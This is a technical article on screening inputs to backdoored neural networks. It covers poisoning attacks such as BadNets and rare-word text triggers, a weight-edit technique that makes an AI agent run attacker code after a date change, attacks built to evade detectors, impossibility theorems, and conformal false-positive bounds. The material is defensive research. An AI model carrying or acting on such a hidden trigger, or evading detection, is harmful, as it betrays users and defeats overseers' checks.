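# Detecting backdoored inputs at inference time: bounding false positives and the Neyman-Pearson optimal rule

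## Backdoored models and the screening of inputs

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker, that overrides the network's normal output whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network answers as it should. This makes a backdoor hard to notice, because people usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on ordinary data, and a backdoored model does well there.

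One response is to leave the model unchanged and check each input for a trigger as it arrives, which is called inference-stage detection. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated this as the statistical problem of finding the detector that catches the most triggered inputs while keeping the rate of false alarms within a set limit. The problem is difficult because the defender has plenty of ordinary inputs to learn from but no triggered ones.

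### How a backdoor gets in

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a small backdoor. They took 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of them, and relabeled all 600 as "7". These 600 images are the poisoned samples, the square is the trigger, and 7 is the target label. The network trained on this mixture classified clean digits with 98.86% accuracy, compared with 98.62% for a network trained without the poisoned samples. When the square was present, the backdoored network classified 99.86% of images as "7", whatever the digit.

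Text models can be backdoored in the same way. The trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", as in the film review "I really love cf this 3D movie", an example from *ONION* (2020). In that paper, Qi, Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model common in text classification, on film reviews, some of which contained a rare trigger word. The model then assigned every triggered test review to the target class. Here the backdoor slightly reduced accuracy on clean reviews, to 90.88% from 92.20% without poisoning. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) cites an earlier attack that had over 99% success with a trigger sentence in only 3% of the training data.

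Models are trained on such data mostly because someone other than the user does the training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who outsources training to a company, or downloads a finished model, and accepts the result if it reaches a target accuracy on the user's own held-out data. The attacker therefore has to control the output on triggered inputs while keeping clean accuracy high enough to pass. In the paper's street-sign model, a yellow Post-it note caused a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Even after the model was retrained for Swedish signs, its accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture.

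An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the model directly, without poisoning its training data. Gu and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who sets the network's weights (its stored numerical parameters) by hand, and *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) lists direct changes to a model's parameters or architecture as a separate class of attack. Microsoft researchers added another example, Lazarus, in November 2026. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes the technique, which picks neurons that rarely activate, repurposes them to recognise a trigger, and refines the resulting patch. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, altering fewer than ten neurons was enough, with no retraining of the model. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date, after which an AI agent in the middle of a routine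 task would download and run the attacker's code.

Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Its researchers found that AI agents can spot such edits to a model's weights when asked to look, though reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam, who pointed out that Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rates for those agents. That criticism seems fair. Lazarus does show that a model can contain a backdoor even if its training data is clean.

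### Where a defender can look

Defences differ in what the defender can see. Someone who holds the training data can try to filter it, typically by looking for a small cluster of samples that the network represents differently from the rest, and then retrain on what remains. Having both clean and poisoned samples to compare is a large advantage. Filtering does not help someone who has downloaded a finished model, and it cannot detect a weight edit like Lazarus, because the training data contains no poisoned samples.

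Scanning checks whether a model contains a backdoor and needs only the model itself. Hou and colleagues describe two common methods: reconstructing a possible trigger, or training a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Scanning language models is an active area of research. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction in the weights to do something when a particular phrase appears, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company identified three practical signals of a poisoned model. A scan assesses only the model, though, so someone who has to keep it running still needs to know which inputs to refuse.

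Hou and colleagues compare input screening to a firewall. They favour it partly because the alternatives usually require training or fine-tuning, which many users of third-party models lack the resources for. In principle, screening works regardless of how the backdoor was inserted, but triggered inputs must differ from clean ones in something the defender can measure, which is a substantial assumption.

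Xian and colleagues assume a defender who can send the model any input but can't change the model or see its training data. For each input, the defender can read the latent representation, which is the vector the network computes just before its final classification step. In an image network, this is the output of the pooling layer after the last convolution; in BERT, it is the vector for a special marker that stands for the whole text. The defender also has a calibration set of clean inputs, 1,000 by default, drawn independently from the same distribution as the clean training data, but has no example or description of the trigger. These assumptions rule out models behind an interface that returns only a label, but they are weaker than those of Hou and colleagues, who assume full access to the weights.

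### Scores and thresholds

A detector of this kind computes a score for each input, where higher means more suspicious, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Take ten inputs, five clean and five triggered, with scores from 1 to 10:

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | triggered | triggered | clean | triggered | triggered | clean | triggered | clean | clean | clean |

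With the threshold at 6, the detector flags four of the five triggered inputs, so its detection power, or true-positive rate (TPR), is 80%. It also flags one of the five clean inputs, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Both rates are defined as probabilities over all inputs of each kind, so ten inputs give only rough estimates. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but cuts the power to 40%. Lowering it to 4 catches every triggered input but raises the FPR to 40%.

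The ROC curve plots power against FPR at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Here the triggered input scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that triggered inputs tend to look less suspicious than clean ones.

AUROC averages over the whole curve, so it can hide how a detector performs at low FPRs, which matter most to a busy service that can tolerate very few false alarms. Suppose one clean input scored highest, followed by the five triggered inputs and then the other four clean inputs. AUROC would be 0.80, nearly the same as before, but this detector would catch none of the triggered inputs at an FPR of zero and all of them at 20%, where the original caught 40% and 80%.

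### STRIP, and the attacks that came after it

STRIP, from 2019, relies on the trigger being strong. If a small square turns every digit into a 7, it should still do so when the digit is half obscured. Gao and colleagues blend each incoming image with, say, 100 clean images and run the blends through the network. For each blend they compute the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. They flag the input if the average entropy over the blends is low. With higher scores meaning more suspicion, the score is the negative of this average. Entropy measures how confident the network is on each blend, not whether its predictions agree across blends, so a clean image whose blends all got confident but different answers would also look suspicious. In practice, blending tends to blur clean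 images enough to make the network unsure.

Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean inputs, by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and taking, for instance, its 1st percentile. With thresholds set this way, STRIP missed none of the triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). It missed 1.85% with the square trigger on digits, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that a 1% false-alarm setting always keeps misses below 1%. The normal fit is also unreliable. For the same square, a false-alarm setting of 0.05% puts the threshold below zero, although entropy cannot be negative. If the fitted curve is wrong, the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the chosen one. Xian and colleagues' cap on the false-alarm rate avoids this weakness because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores.

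The running cost is modest. On traffic signs ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to an original 4.6.

Gao and colleagues found a weakness in their own method, STRIP. They trained a backdoor whose trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (98.20% success) and mostly failed on the others (19.7% on ships, 12.4% on trucks). Such a trigger no longer overrides the rest of the image, and they acknowledged that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender has triggered samples to study.

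Other attackers moved away from the bold square altogether. Xian and colleagues reran STRIP against ten attacks, with these AUROC values:

| Attack | The trigger in a phrase | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch: a fixed square in one place | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TrojanNN | patch, with a pattern tuned to excite chosen neurons | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Blended | a faint second picture over the whole image | 0.61 | 0.80 |
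| SIG | a faint signal, with training labels left correct | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| WaNet | warping: a slight bending of the image | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Dynamic | sample-specific: a new pattern for each image | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| SSBA | sample-specific and invisible to the eye | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| TaCT | latent-adaptive: active only on chosen classes | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive Blend | latent-adaptive form of the blended trigger | 0.69 | 0.72 |
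| Adaptive Patch | latent-adaptive form of the patch | 0.76 | 0.33 |

"Latent-adaptive" means the attacker designs the poisoning so that triggered inputs lie close to clean ones in the latent representation, which many defences use to detect them. SIG comes from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019). Its poisoned samples keep their correct labels, which makes them harder for a human inspector to spot.

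STRIP is near perfect on the plain patch and at or below chance in several other rows. The Blended row is odd because Gao and colleagues reported no errors of either kind on CIFAR-10 with a large, partly transparent Hello Kitty picture, while Xian and colleagues' blended attack lowers STRIP's score to 0.61 on the same dataset. The gap may come from the networks, since Gao and colleagues used one with eight layers and Xian and colleagues used the larger ResNet18, or from the strength of the overlay, which may also differ. Either way, a detector's score against a named attack applies only to the set-up tested, and small changes to that set-up can matter a great deal.

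### ONION

ONION screens text roughly as STRIP screens images, but it relies on fluency. A random "cf" makes a sentence less fluent, so deleting it should make the sentence more fluent. Qi and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity under a language model, GPT-2. Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. If p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i, the suspicion score of word i is p₀ − pᵢ. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. Qi and colleagues use clean data to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

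ONION cut attack success from 100% to 38% for BERT on film reviews with a rare-word trigger. It found and deleted the trigger in 690 of 912 triggered reviews. The attack still worked on 18% of those 690, and on all of the other 222. When the trigger was a whole sentence, success fell only to about 76%, presumably because deleting one word from a fluent sentence doesn't make it more fluent.

ONION repairs inputs rather than rejecting them, but its published counts can be used to estimate how it would perform as a screen. Flagging every review that loses at least one word would catch 709 of the 912 triggered reviews, a power of 78%. It would also flag 524 of the 1,821 clean ones, an FPR of 29%, which few services could tolerate. This rate does little harm in ONION's intended use, because deleting a stray word from a clean review barely affects its classification. *Expose Backdoors on the Way*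 (2022) later turned the method into a detector that scores a whole text by how much deleting a word changes its perplexity.

ONION has less to detect in newer text attacks, since a text can carry a style without containing any odd words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which studies triggers made of emotional style, reports results on news articles after ONION had cleaned the inputs. The success rate of an attack called CBA dropped to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while two others, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, stayed at 98% or higher.

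Xian and colleagues object that both detectors rely on clues specific to one kind of data. Images, for example, have no counterpart to a word that can be deleted. Image and text networks both compute a latent vector for every input, so Xian and colleagues look for the trigger in those vectors.

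## Screening as a hypothesis test, and why detection power cannot be guaranteed in general

Xian and colleagues treat screening an input as a hypothesis test. Let X be the incoming input, S a random clean input, and T a transformation the defender picks, such as mapping an input to its latent representation. The test is between the default claim, H0, that T(X) and T(S) have the same distribution, and the alternative, H1, that their distributions differ.

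A detector consists of T, a score s and a threshold τ, and flags X when s(T(X)) ≥ τ. Xian and colleagues describe the score as the chance that the input is clean, but their rule flags high scores, so the description must be backwards. T can depend on the model and the calibration set, but not on the input's true label, which the defender doesn't know.

STRIP fits this scheme. Its T(X) is the network's predictions for the blended copies of X, and its score is the negated average entropy of those predictions. In a latent-distance detector, such as the one by Xian and colleagues, T(X) is the latent vector and the score is its distance from the average latent vector of the calibration set.

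T can also be as crude as the predicted class. For the digit network that Gao and colleagues backdoored, flagging every image classified as a 7 would catch 99.86% of triggered images, but it would also flag about a tenth of clean images (the real 7s).

### The Neyman-Pearson criterion

Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare such detectors. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. The overall error rate is π₀ × FPR + π₁ × (1 − power), where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of clean and triggered inputs. The attacker chooses π₁, and the defender does not know it.

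Xian and colleagues therefore use the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which keeps the two kinds of error apart:

maximise P(flag | triggered) subject to P(flag | clean) ≤ α.

The defender sets α according to how many false alarms the service can tolerate. If the defender knew both distributions, the best detector would flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio (Neyman and Pearson, 1933).

The defender has a sample from the clean distribution, which is all the FPR constraint depends on, but has no data from the triggered distribution, on which the objective, power, depends. This is why H1 is only "not clean". A more natural H1 would be that T(X) has the triggered distribution, but nobody can write that distribution down without knowing the trigger. Xian and colleagues add that without some assumption about the triggered distribution, no one can prove anything about power.

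The looser H1 differs slightly from the hypothesis that X carries a trigger. A picture from a broken camera can fall under H1 without containing a trigger, and a triggered input can fall under H0 if T erases whatever the trigger added. The second mismatch is more dangerous for the defender, and it limits the power the test can achieve.

### A ceiling on power

P is the distribution of T(X) when X is clean, and Q is its distribution when X is triggered. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

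Let A be the set of values of T(X) that the detector flags. Then its FPR is P(A), its power is Q(A), and

power = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.1 and the cap on false positives is 5%, no score computed from T(X) can catch more than 15% of triggered inputs.

The choice of T can lower this ceiling but never raise it. For any set A of transformed values, the raw inputs that T maps into A have the same total probability as A. So any difference between the clean and backdoored distributions after the transformation was already there before it, and the raw distributions may differ more. The same holds for a random T like STRIP's, because it holds for each fixed choice of blending images and therefore on average over those choices. Defenders transform inputs anyway, because 1,000 clean images are far too few to learn much about a distribution over 3,072 raw pixel values.

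In the digit example, where T is the predicted class, "7" has probability about 0.10 under P and 0.9986 under Q, so the distance is about 0.90. At α = 10%, the ceiling is 99.86%, and flagging every 7 reaches it. However, a high ceiling doesn't imply high power at a low FPR. At α = 1%, the ceiling is still about 91%, but the best detector that uses only the predicted class flags a random tenth of the 7s and catches about 10% of triggered images.

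The same arithmetic applies to the latent representation. The network computes its predicted class from the latent vector, so the latent distributions of clean and triggered inputs must be at least as far apart as the distributions of their predicted classes. An attack that works therefore always leaves some difference between the two latent distributions. In Xian and colleagues' image experiments, most attacks sent more than 98% of triggered inputs to the target class. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the clean images, the latent distance for those attacks is at least about 0.88. For SIG and Adaptive Blend, which succeeded only about 80% of the time, it is at least about 0.70.

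An attacker can still make triggered inputs hard to detect. If their latent vectors were indistinguishable from those of clean images in the target class, and there were ten equally common classes, a defender who knew the target class could reach a power of 10α, or 10% at a 1% cap on the false positive rate (FPR), α. If the defender didn't know the target class, any fixed detector would do no better on average than flagging inputs at random. Its power, averaged over the ten possible target classes, would exactly equal its FPR, because the ten classes together make up the clean distribution.

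### A backdoor that a given detector never flags

A large distance between the clean and triggered distributions guarantees only that some detector would work, and the defender has to choose one without seeing a trigger. Any detector with an FPR of at most α leaves at least 1 − α of the clean distribution unflagged. Within the unflagged values, there is a small region B that has probability at most 0.001 under the clean distribution. If every triggered input lands in B, the distance between the two distributions is at least 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, which is close to its maximum, but the detector's power is zero. For a latent-distance detector, B could be a tiny ball around the clean average, where the scores are lowest.

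A real trigger may be unable to do this, because the attacker controls the triggered distribution only indirectly, by choosing a change to make to inputs, such as adding a patch, and then training or editing the model. The change also has to work on whatever input the attacker wants misclassified. WaNet pushed STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 below chance, but that is still far from never being flagged.

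Learning theory also limits the attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. If training on labelled examples produces a model that responds to the right inputs, the training procedure is a method for learning the trigger rule from examples, so poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. The attack and a defender's attempt to reconstruct the rule succeeded together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule an instance of a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

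This excludes a region B scattered at random over the input space, but not one with a simple shape, such as a small ball. It also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as Lazarus does. Kaneko's defender also has access to the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, whereas a defender who screens inputs usually has no such examples.

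### The impossibility theorem

In the argument about B, we start from a fixed detector and find a backdoor that defeats it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result, which covers detectors that can use the training data beforehand.

They begin with whole models. A fair coin decides whether a training set of N samples is clean or backdoored. In the backdoored case, each sample comes from a backdoor distribution with probability γ and from the clean distribution otherwise. The detector has to work out how the coin fell. Its error is the average of its two error rates, so guessing gives ½. Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, ordered by what they know:

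| Detector | What it has |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | the trained model and some extra clean samples |
| Type 1 | the training set and some extra clean samples |
| Type 2 | the training set and the exact clean distribution |
| Type 3 | the training set, the exact clean distribution and the exact backdoor distribution |

A detector in any row can do whatever the one above it can. A defender with the training set can train the model, one who knows the clean distribution can draw clean samples from it, and one with a Type 3 detector can ignore the information about the backdoor. So if Type 2 detection is impossible, Types 0 and 1 are also impossible, however many clean samples the defender collects.

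Type 3 is the problem Neyman and Pearson solved. The smallest possible error is ½ − ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole clean training set and the whole backdoored one. This is equivalent to the ceiling on power, because the error is (FPR + 1 − power)/2.

Pichler and colleagues first find that it is not enough to assume that the clean and backdoor distributions differ, since the difference can be arbitrarily small. They therefore allow only pairs whose distance is at least 1 − b for some small b (their symbol is β). With b = 0.001 and γ = 1, a Type 3 detector needs only one sample to reach an error of 0.0005.

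A Type 2 detector loses this advantage entirely. Let K be the number of different samples that could exist. If K is infinite, every Type 2 detector has a worst-case error of ½, the same as a coin flip. If K is finite, keeping the worst-case error down to R requires a training set of size

N ≥ ½ ln 2R + √(¼ (ln 2R)² + (bK − 1) ln(1/(2R))).

For large K this is roughly √(bK ln(1/(2R))).

In the proof, the attacker hides the backdoor among clean samples. Let the clean distribution be uniform over all K values. The attacker draws about M = bK of these values at random and makes the backdoor distribution uniform over the values drawn. The distance between the two distributions is then at least 1 − b, but the detector doesn't know which values the attacker drew. As long as the backdoored training set doesn't use the same draw twice, it looks exactly like a clean one. Such repeats become likely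 only when N gets close to √M, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

Pichler and colleagues applied the formula to real datasets, with a permitted error of 0.1 and b = 0.001. CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 training samples, and it has 50,000. MNIST would need 10^942, or 10^116 if every pixel were purely black or white. The requirement is close to feasible only for small tabular datasets. Heart Disease would need about 10^5 samples. Iris would need about 60 and has 150, so it is the only one of these datasets with enough samples.

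Passing doesn't mean that detection works. Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result, using a Type 2 detector that compares how often each value occurs in the training set with its clean probability. The detector reports a backdoor if the total variation distance between the two is at least γ(1 − b)/2, and it achieves an error of R whenever

R > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − b)²/K²).

With ten possible values, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same R and b, about 26,500 samples are enough. But the required number grows roughly as K², while the impossibility bound grows only as √K. For Iris, this method would need more than 10^13 flowers, even if every sample in the backdoored training set were poisoned. The theorems don't establish whether a sample size between 60 and 10^13 would be enough.

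### From whole models to single inputs

Screening differs from testing a whole model because the detector has to classify one incoming input. Pichler and colleagues treat this case in a corollary, where the Type 2 detector receives the training set, the clean distribution and the input. Let r be the probability that the model and the input are both clean or the probability that the model is backdoored and the input triggered, whichever is smaller. If K is infinite, the worst-case error of any detector is at least r. For finite K, the earlier formula applies with R/r in place of 2R. The proof adds the input to the training set as one more sample and applies the theorem for whole models.

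If one input in a thousand is triggered and most models are clean, r is only 0.001. A detector that never flags anything has an error of exactly r, so the corollary means that no universal detector has a lower error than this one.

If the defender is certain that the model is backdoored, r is zero and the corollary is vacuous. This gap matters because most published tests use only backdoored models, as Pichler and colleagues complain. The construction in their proof still covers this case. A triggered input differs from a fresh clean one only if the attacker's draw behind it already appears in the training set, which has probability at most N/M. Averaged over the attacker's possible choices, power can therefore exceed the FPR by at most N/M, which is practically zero for images.

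### How far the theorem reaches

The figure for CIFAR-10 counts every possible arrangement of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. The proof assumes a clean distribution that is uniform over these arrangements, which is very different from the distribution of photographs. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every pair of distributions over images of this size, a much stronger requirement than working on photographs.

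Restricting the clean distribution to photographs doesn't solve the defender's problem by itself. The hiding argument holds whenever the clean distribution is spread so thinly that the attacker's M draws account for little of its probability. There are far fewer plausible photographs than pixel arrangements, but still far more than anyone could collect. The required number of samples would fall, but probably not to a practical level.

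A more serious objection is that the backdoor in the proof wouldn't make a network misbehave. Its poisoned samples, including their labels, are drawn from the clean distribution, so a network trained on them would learn normal behavior. The theorem requires the two distributions to be far apart, but it doesn't require the backdoor distribution to cause misbehavior. Real triggered inputs have to change the model's output, which leaves evidence.

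Pichler and colleagues give an example of an attack that works and escapes detection. Their data form two classes in the plane, and the detector projects each sample onto one fixed direction, then tests whether the projections have the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of some samples and shifts them so that the projections keep their distribution. With half of the 150 samples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and so did not detect the poisoning, although it had changed the decision boundary of the classifier trained on the data.

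The detector in this example is very weak because it tests only one direction. In the perpendicular direction, the same shift and label flip move the poisoned samples away from the clean ones by about seven standard deviations of the clean data, so a defender who also tested that direction would easily catch them. The example confirms that an attacker who knows the detector has a large advantage, but it doesn't show that a working trigger can defeat every reasonable detector.

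Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing universal detectors is "an exercise in futility" and that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack. They add that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. The theorem supports both statements, but it does not settle whether the triggers attackers can build in practice are restricted enough for a modest assumption to suffice.

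### Which assumptions help

Pichler and colleagues connect this question to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the problem of recognising inputs from outside a model's training distribution. The problem is learnable for a given set of clean and OOD pairs if some method, using only clean samples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error on every pair as the number of samples grows. They prove that OOD detection is learnable for the datasets in question exactly when a Type 1 detector with enough clean samples can get arbitrarily close to a Type 3 detector. In that case, a defender with enough clean samples can detect backdoors almost as well without knowing the backdoor distribution as with it.

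Much therefore depends on which pairs the attacker can produce. The definition of learnability comes from earlier work by Fang and colleagues. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, then gives conditions under which out-of-distribution detection is learnable in some practical settings.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines what kind of separation between clean and OOD inputs is enough for detection. If the two never overlap, a defender who knew the clean distribution exactly could flag everything outside it. The paper shows that this separation is not enough for a defender who has only samples, because OOD inputs could occupy the gaps between any finite set of clean ones.

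Detection becomes learnable if clean and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if no permitted OOD distribution consistent with the clean samples could have produced it. When the minimum distance is known, the method flags any input farther than that distance from every clean sample. The number of samples needed may depend on the unknown clean distribution, unless the spread of clean inputs has a known limit.

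When it measures distance between latent vectors, their rule is the simplest form of latent-distance detector. Such a detector relies on a gap between the latent vectors of clean and backdoored inputs. Latent-adaptive attacks try to remove this gap, and the guarantee disappears to the extent that they succeed.

An assumption about how the trigger is chosen can also help. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the attacker chooses an ordinary function, a trigger input is drawn at random, and the attacker then alters the function to change its output on that input. The altered function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

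Here the trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, so examining the input alone is useless. The defender examines the function instead. They collect a small random sample of its answers, use a learning algorithm to predict its answer on the suspect input, and repeat this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with what the function returns, they flag the input. They keep each sample small because a large one might include other inputs on which the function has changed.

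The defender's best achievable probability of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so for them this result covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs. The result also places no limit on the defender's computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can win against arbitrary circuits of realistic size. They also point out that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

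Experiments can't replace assumptions of this kind. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which tests whole models, acknowledges that its experiments could not cover the open-ended set of possible backdoor distributions. Experiments also can't cover every attack designed around a known detector.

Xian and colleagues derive their result about detection power by assuming that clean data follow a normal distribution, that the model is a linear classifier, and that the trigger adds one fixed vector of known length to every input. Real networks satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. The bound on false positives doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it involves only clean inputs.

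## Setting a threshold that provably caps false positives

Suppose a defender has scored 19 clean inputs and another clean input arrives. If all 20 come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest score. A detector that flags an input only when its score beats all 19 therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of flagging this clean one. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any score without the kind of fitted curve that STRIP relies on.

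The same idea extends to any rank. Let F(t) be the probability that a clean score is at most t. If scores vary continuously, F(S) for a random clean score S is uniform between 0 and 1. Applying F also keeps the scores in order. The ranks of clean scores therefore have the same distribution as the ranks of uniform random numbers, so the defender doesn't need to know F.

The defender sorts the n calibration scores in increasing order, s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎, then picks a rank k and flags every input that scores above s₍ₖ₎. A higher k means fewer false positives but also fewer detections, so the defender wants the lowest rank that keeps the FPR under α.

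### A cap that holds on average

The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and a new clean score is equally likely to land in any of them. Since n + 1 − k of the gaps lie above s₍ₖ₎,

P(flag | clean) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

The probability of a false alarm is at most α when k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), so the lowest suitable rank is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, written k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Statisticians call this split conformal calibration, where "split" means keeping the calibration data separate from any data used to build the score. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, and the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

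*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) expresses the rule through p-values. In the backdoor setting, an input's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's own. The detector flags the input if its p-value is at most α. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, this again means a score above the 951st lowest calibration score.

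The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the probability is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A defender draws one calibration set, sets one threshold, and may use it for months. The detector's FPR at that threshold may be above or below 5%.

By the same rank argument, this FPR equals 1 − F(s₍ₖ₎), where F(s₍ₖ₎) is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The FPR therefore follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters n + 1 − k and k. For the 951st score of 1,000, this is Beta(50, 951). The FPR then falls between 3.9% and 6.2% in nine calibration sets out of ten, but it exceeds 5% in 48% of all calibration sets, so a defender who uses this threshold can't guarantee a 5% cap.

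### CBD and its safety margin

Xian and colleagues want a guarantee for the particular calibration set the defender has. Their procedure, conformal backdoor detection (CBD), takes a second setting, the violation rate δ. This is the highest probability the defender will accept that the calibration set they draw leaves the FPR above α.

Let F̂(t) be the fraction of calibration scores that are at most t. CBD chooses the threshold λ so that

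F̂(λ) = 1 − α + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Without ε, the defender would flag any input that scores higher than a fraction 1 − α of the calibration set. The ε adds a margin in case the calibration scores are low by chance.

The proof rests on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, F̂(t) and F(t) differ by at most ε at every t simultaneously. Whenever that holds,

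FPR = 1 − F(λ) ≤ 1 − F̂(λ) + ε = 1 − (1 − α + ε) + ε = α.

The inequality must hold for every t because λ depends on the same calibration scores as F̂. A bound for a single t fixed in advance would not directly apply to λ.

This is Theorem 1 of Xian and colleagues. It assumes that the calibration inputs and the new clean input are drawn independently from the same distribution, that the scores are independent and continuous, and that α is greater than ε. It does not depend on the network, the kind of data or the attack.

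With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 5%, the margin ε is 4.29 percentage points and the equation gives F̂(λ) = 0.9929. F̂ is always a multiple of 0.001, so the defender rounds up to 0.993 and sets λ to the 993rd lowest score, which leaves seven calibration scores above it. The FPR then averages 0.8%, about a sixth of the 5% limit. Under the Beta distribution, the chance that it exceeds 5% is about 10⁻¹⁴, far below the 5% chance the defender had accepted.

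Most of this waste comes from the proof. The DKW inequality has to cover the middle of the distribution, where F̂ fluctuates most. At n = 1,000, the standard deviation of F̂ is 1.6 percentage points at the median but only 0.7 at the score that 5% of clean inputs exceed. CBD therefore applies a margin sized for the median to a threshold far out in the tail. The margin is also larger because it guards against calibration scores that run too high, which would only lower the FPR.

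Vovk proves a similar guarantee by applying the one-sided Hoeffding inequality at a single point. This replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and lowers the threshold to the 990th score. He also gives a bound whose margin shrinks for small error rates, which lowers the threshold to the 971st score in this example. All of these thresholds are valid, but the simpler formulas give stricter ones that use less of the allowed false-positive rate.

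CBD's margin lets the defender choose α after looking at the calibration scores. Because the DKW inequality holds at every t at once, the guarantee still holds as long as α stays above ε. The exact method below covers only an α fixed in advance, but this restriction matters little to a defender who already knows how many false alarms are acceptable.

Xian and colleagues tested the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ten attacks, varying α from 0 to 1 and averaging the measured FPR over ten repetitions. They report that the average consistently matched the theoretical bound. It should have been about four percentage points below the bound, a gap that is easy to miss on a 0–100% axis. An average of ten runs also can't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns how often the FPR exceeds α. Split conformal calibration would pass the same test despite exceeding α in nearly half of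 the runs.

### The exact rank

The defender can calculate the violation rate exactly, without any inequality. Let q be the threshold whose FPR is exactly α, so that a clean score falls below q with probability 1 − α. The defender doesn't know q. Using s₍ₖ₎ as the threshold gives an FPR above α exactly when s₍ₖ₎ is below q, which happens when at least k of the n calibration scores fall below q. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so their number follows a binomial distribution:

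P(FPR > α) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. The defender uses the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ.

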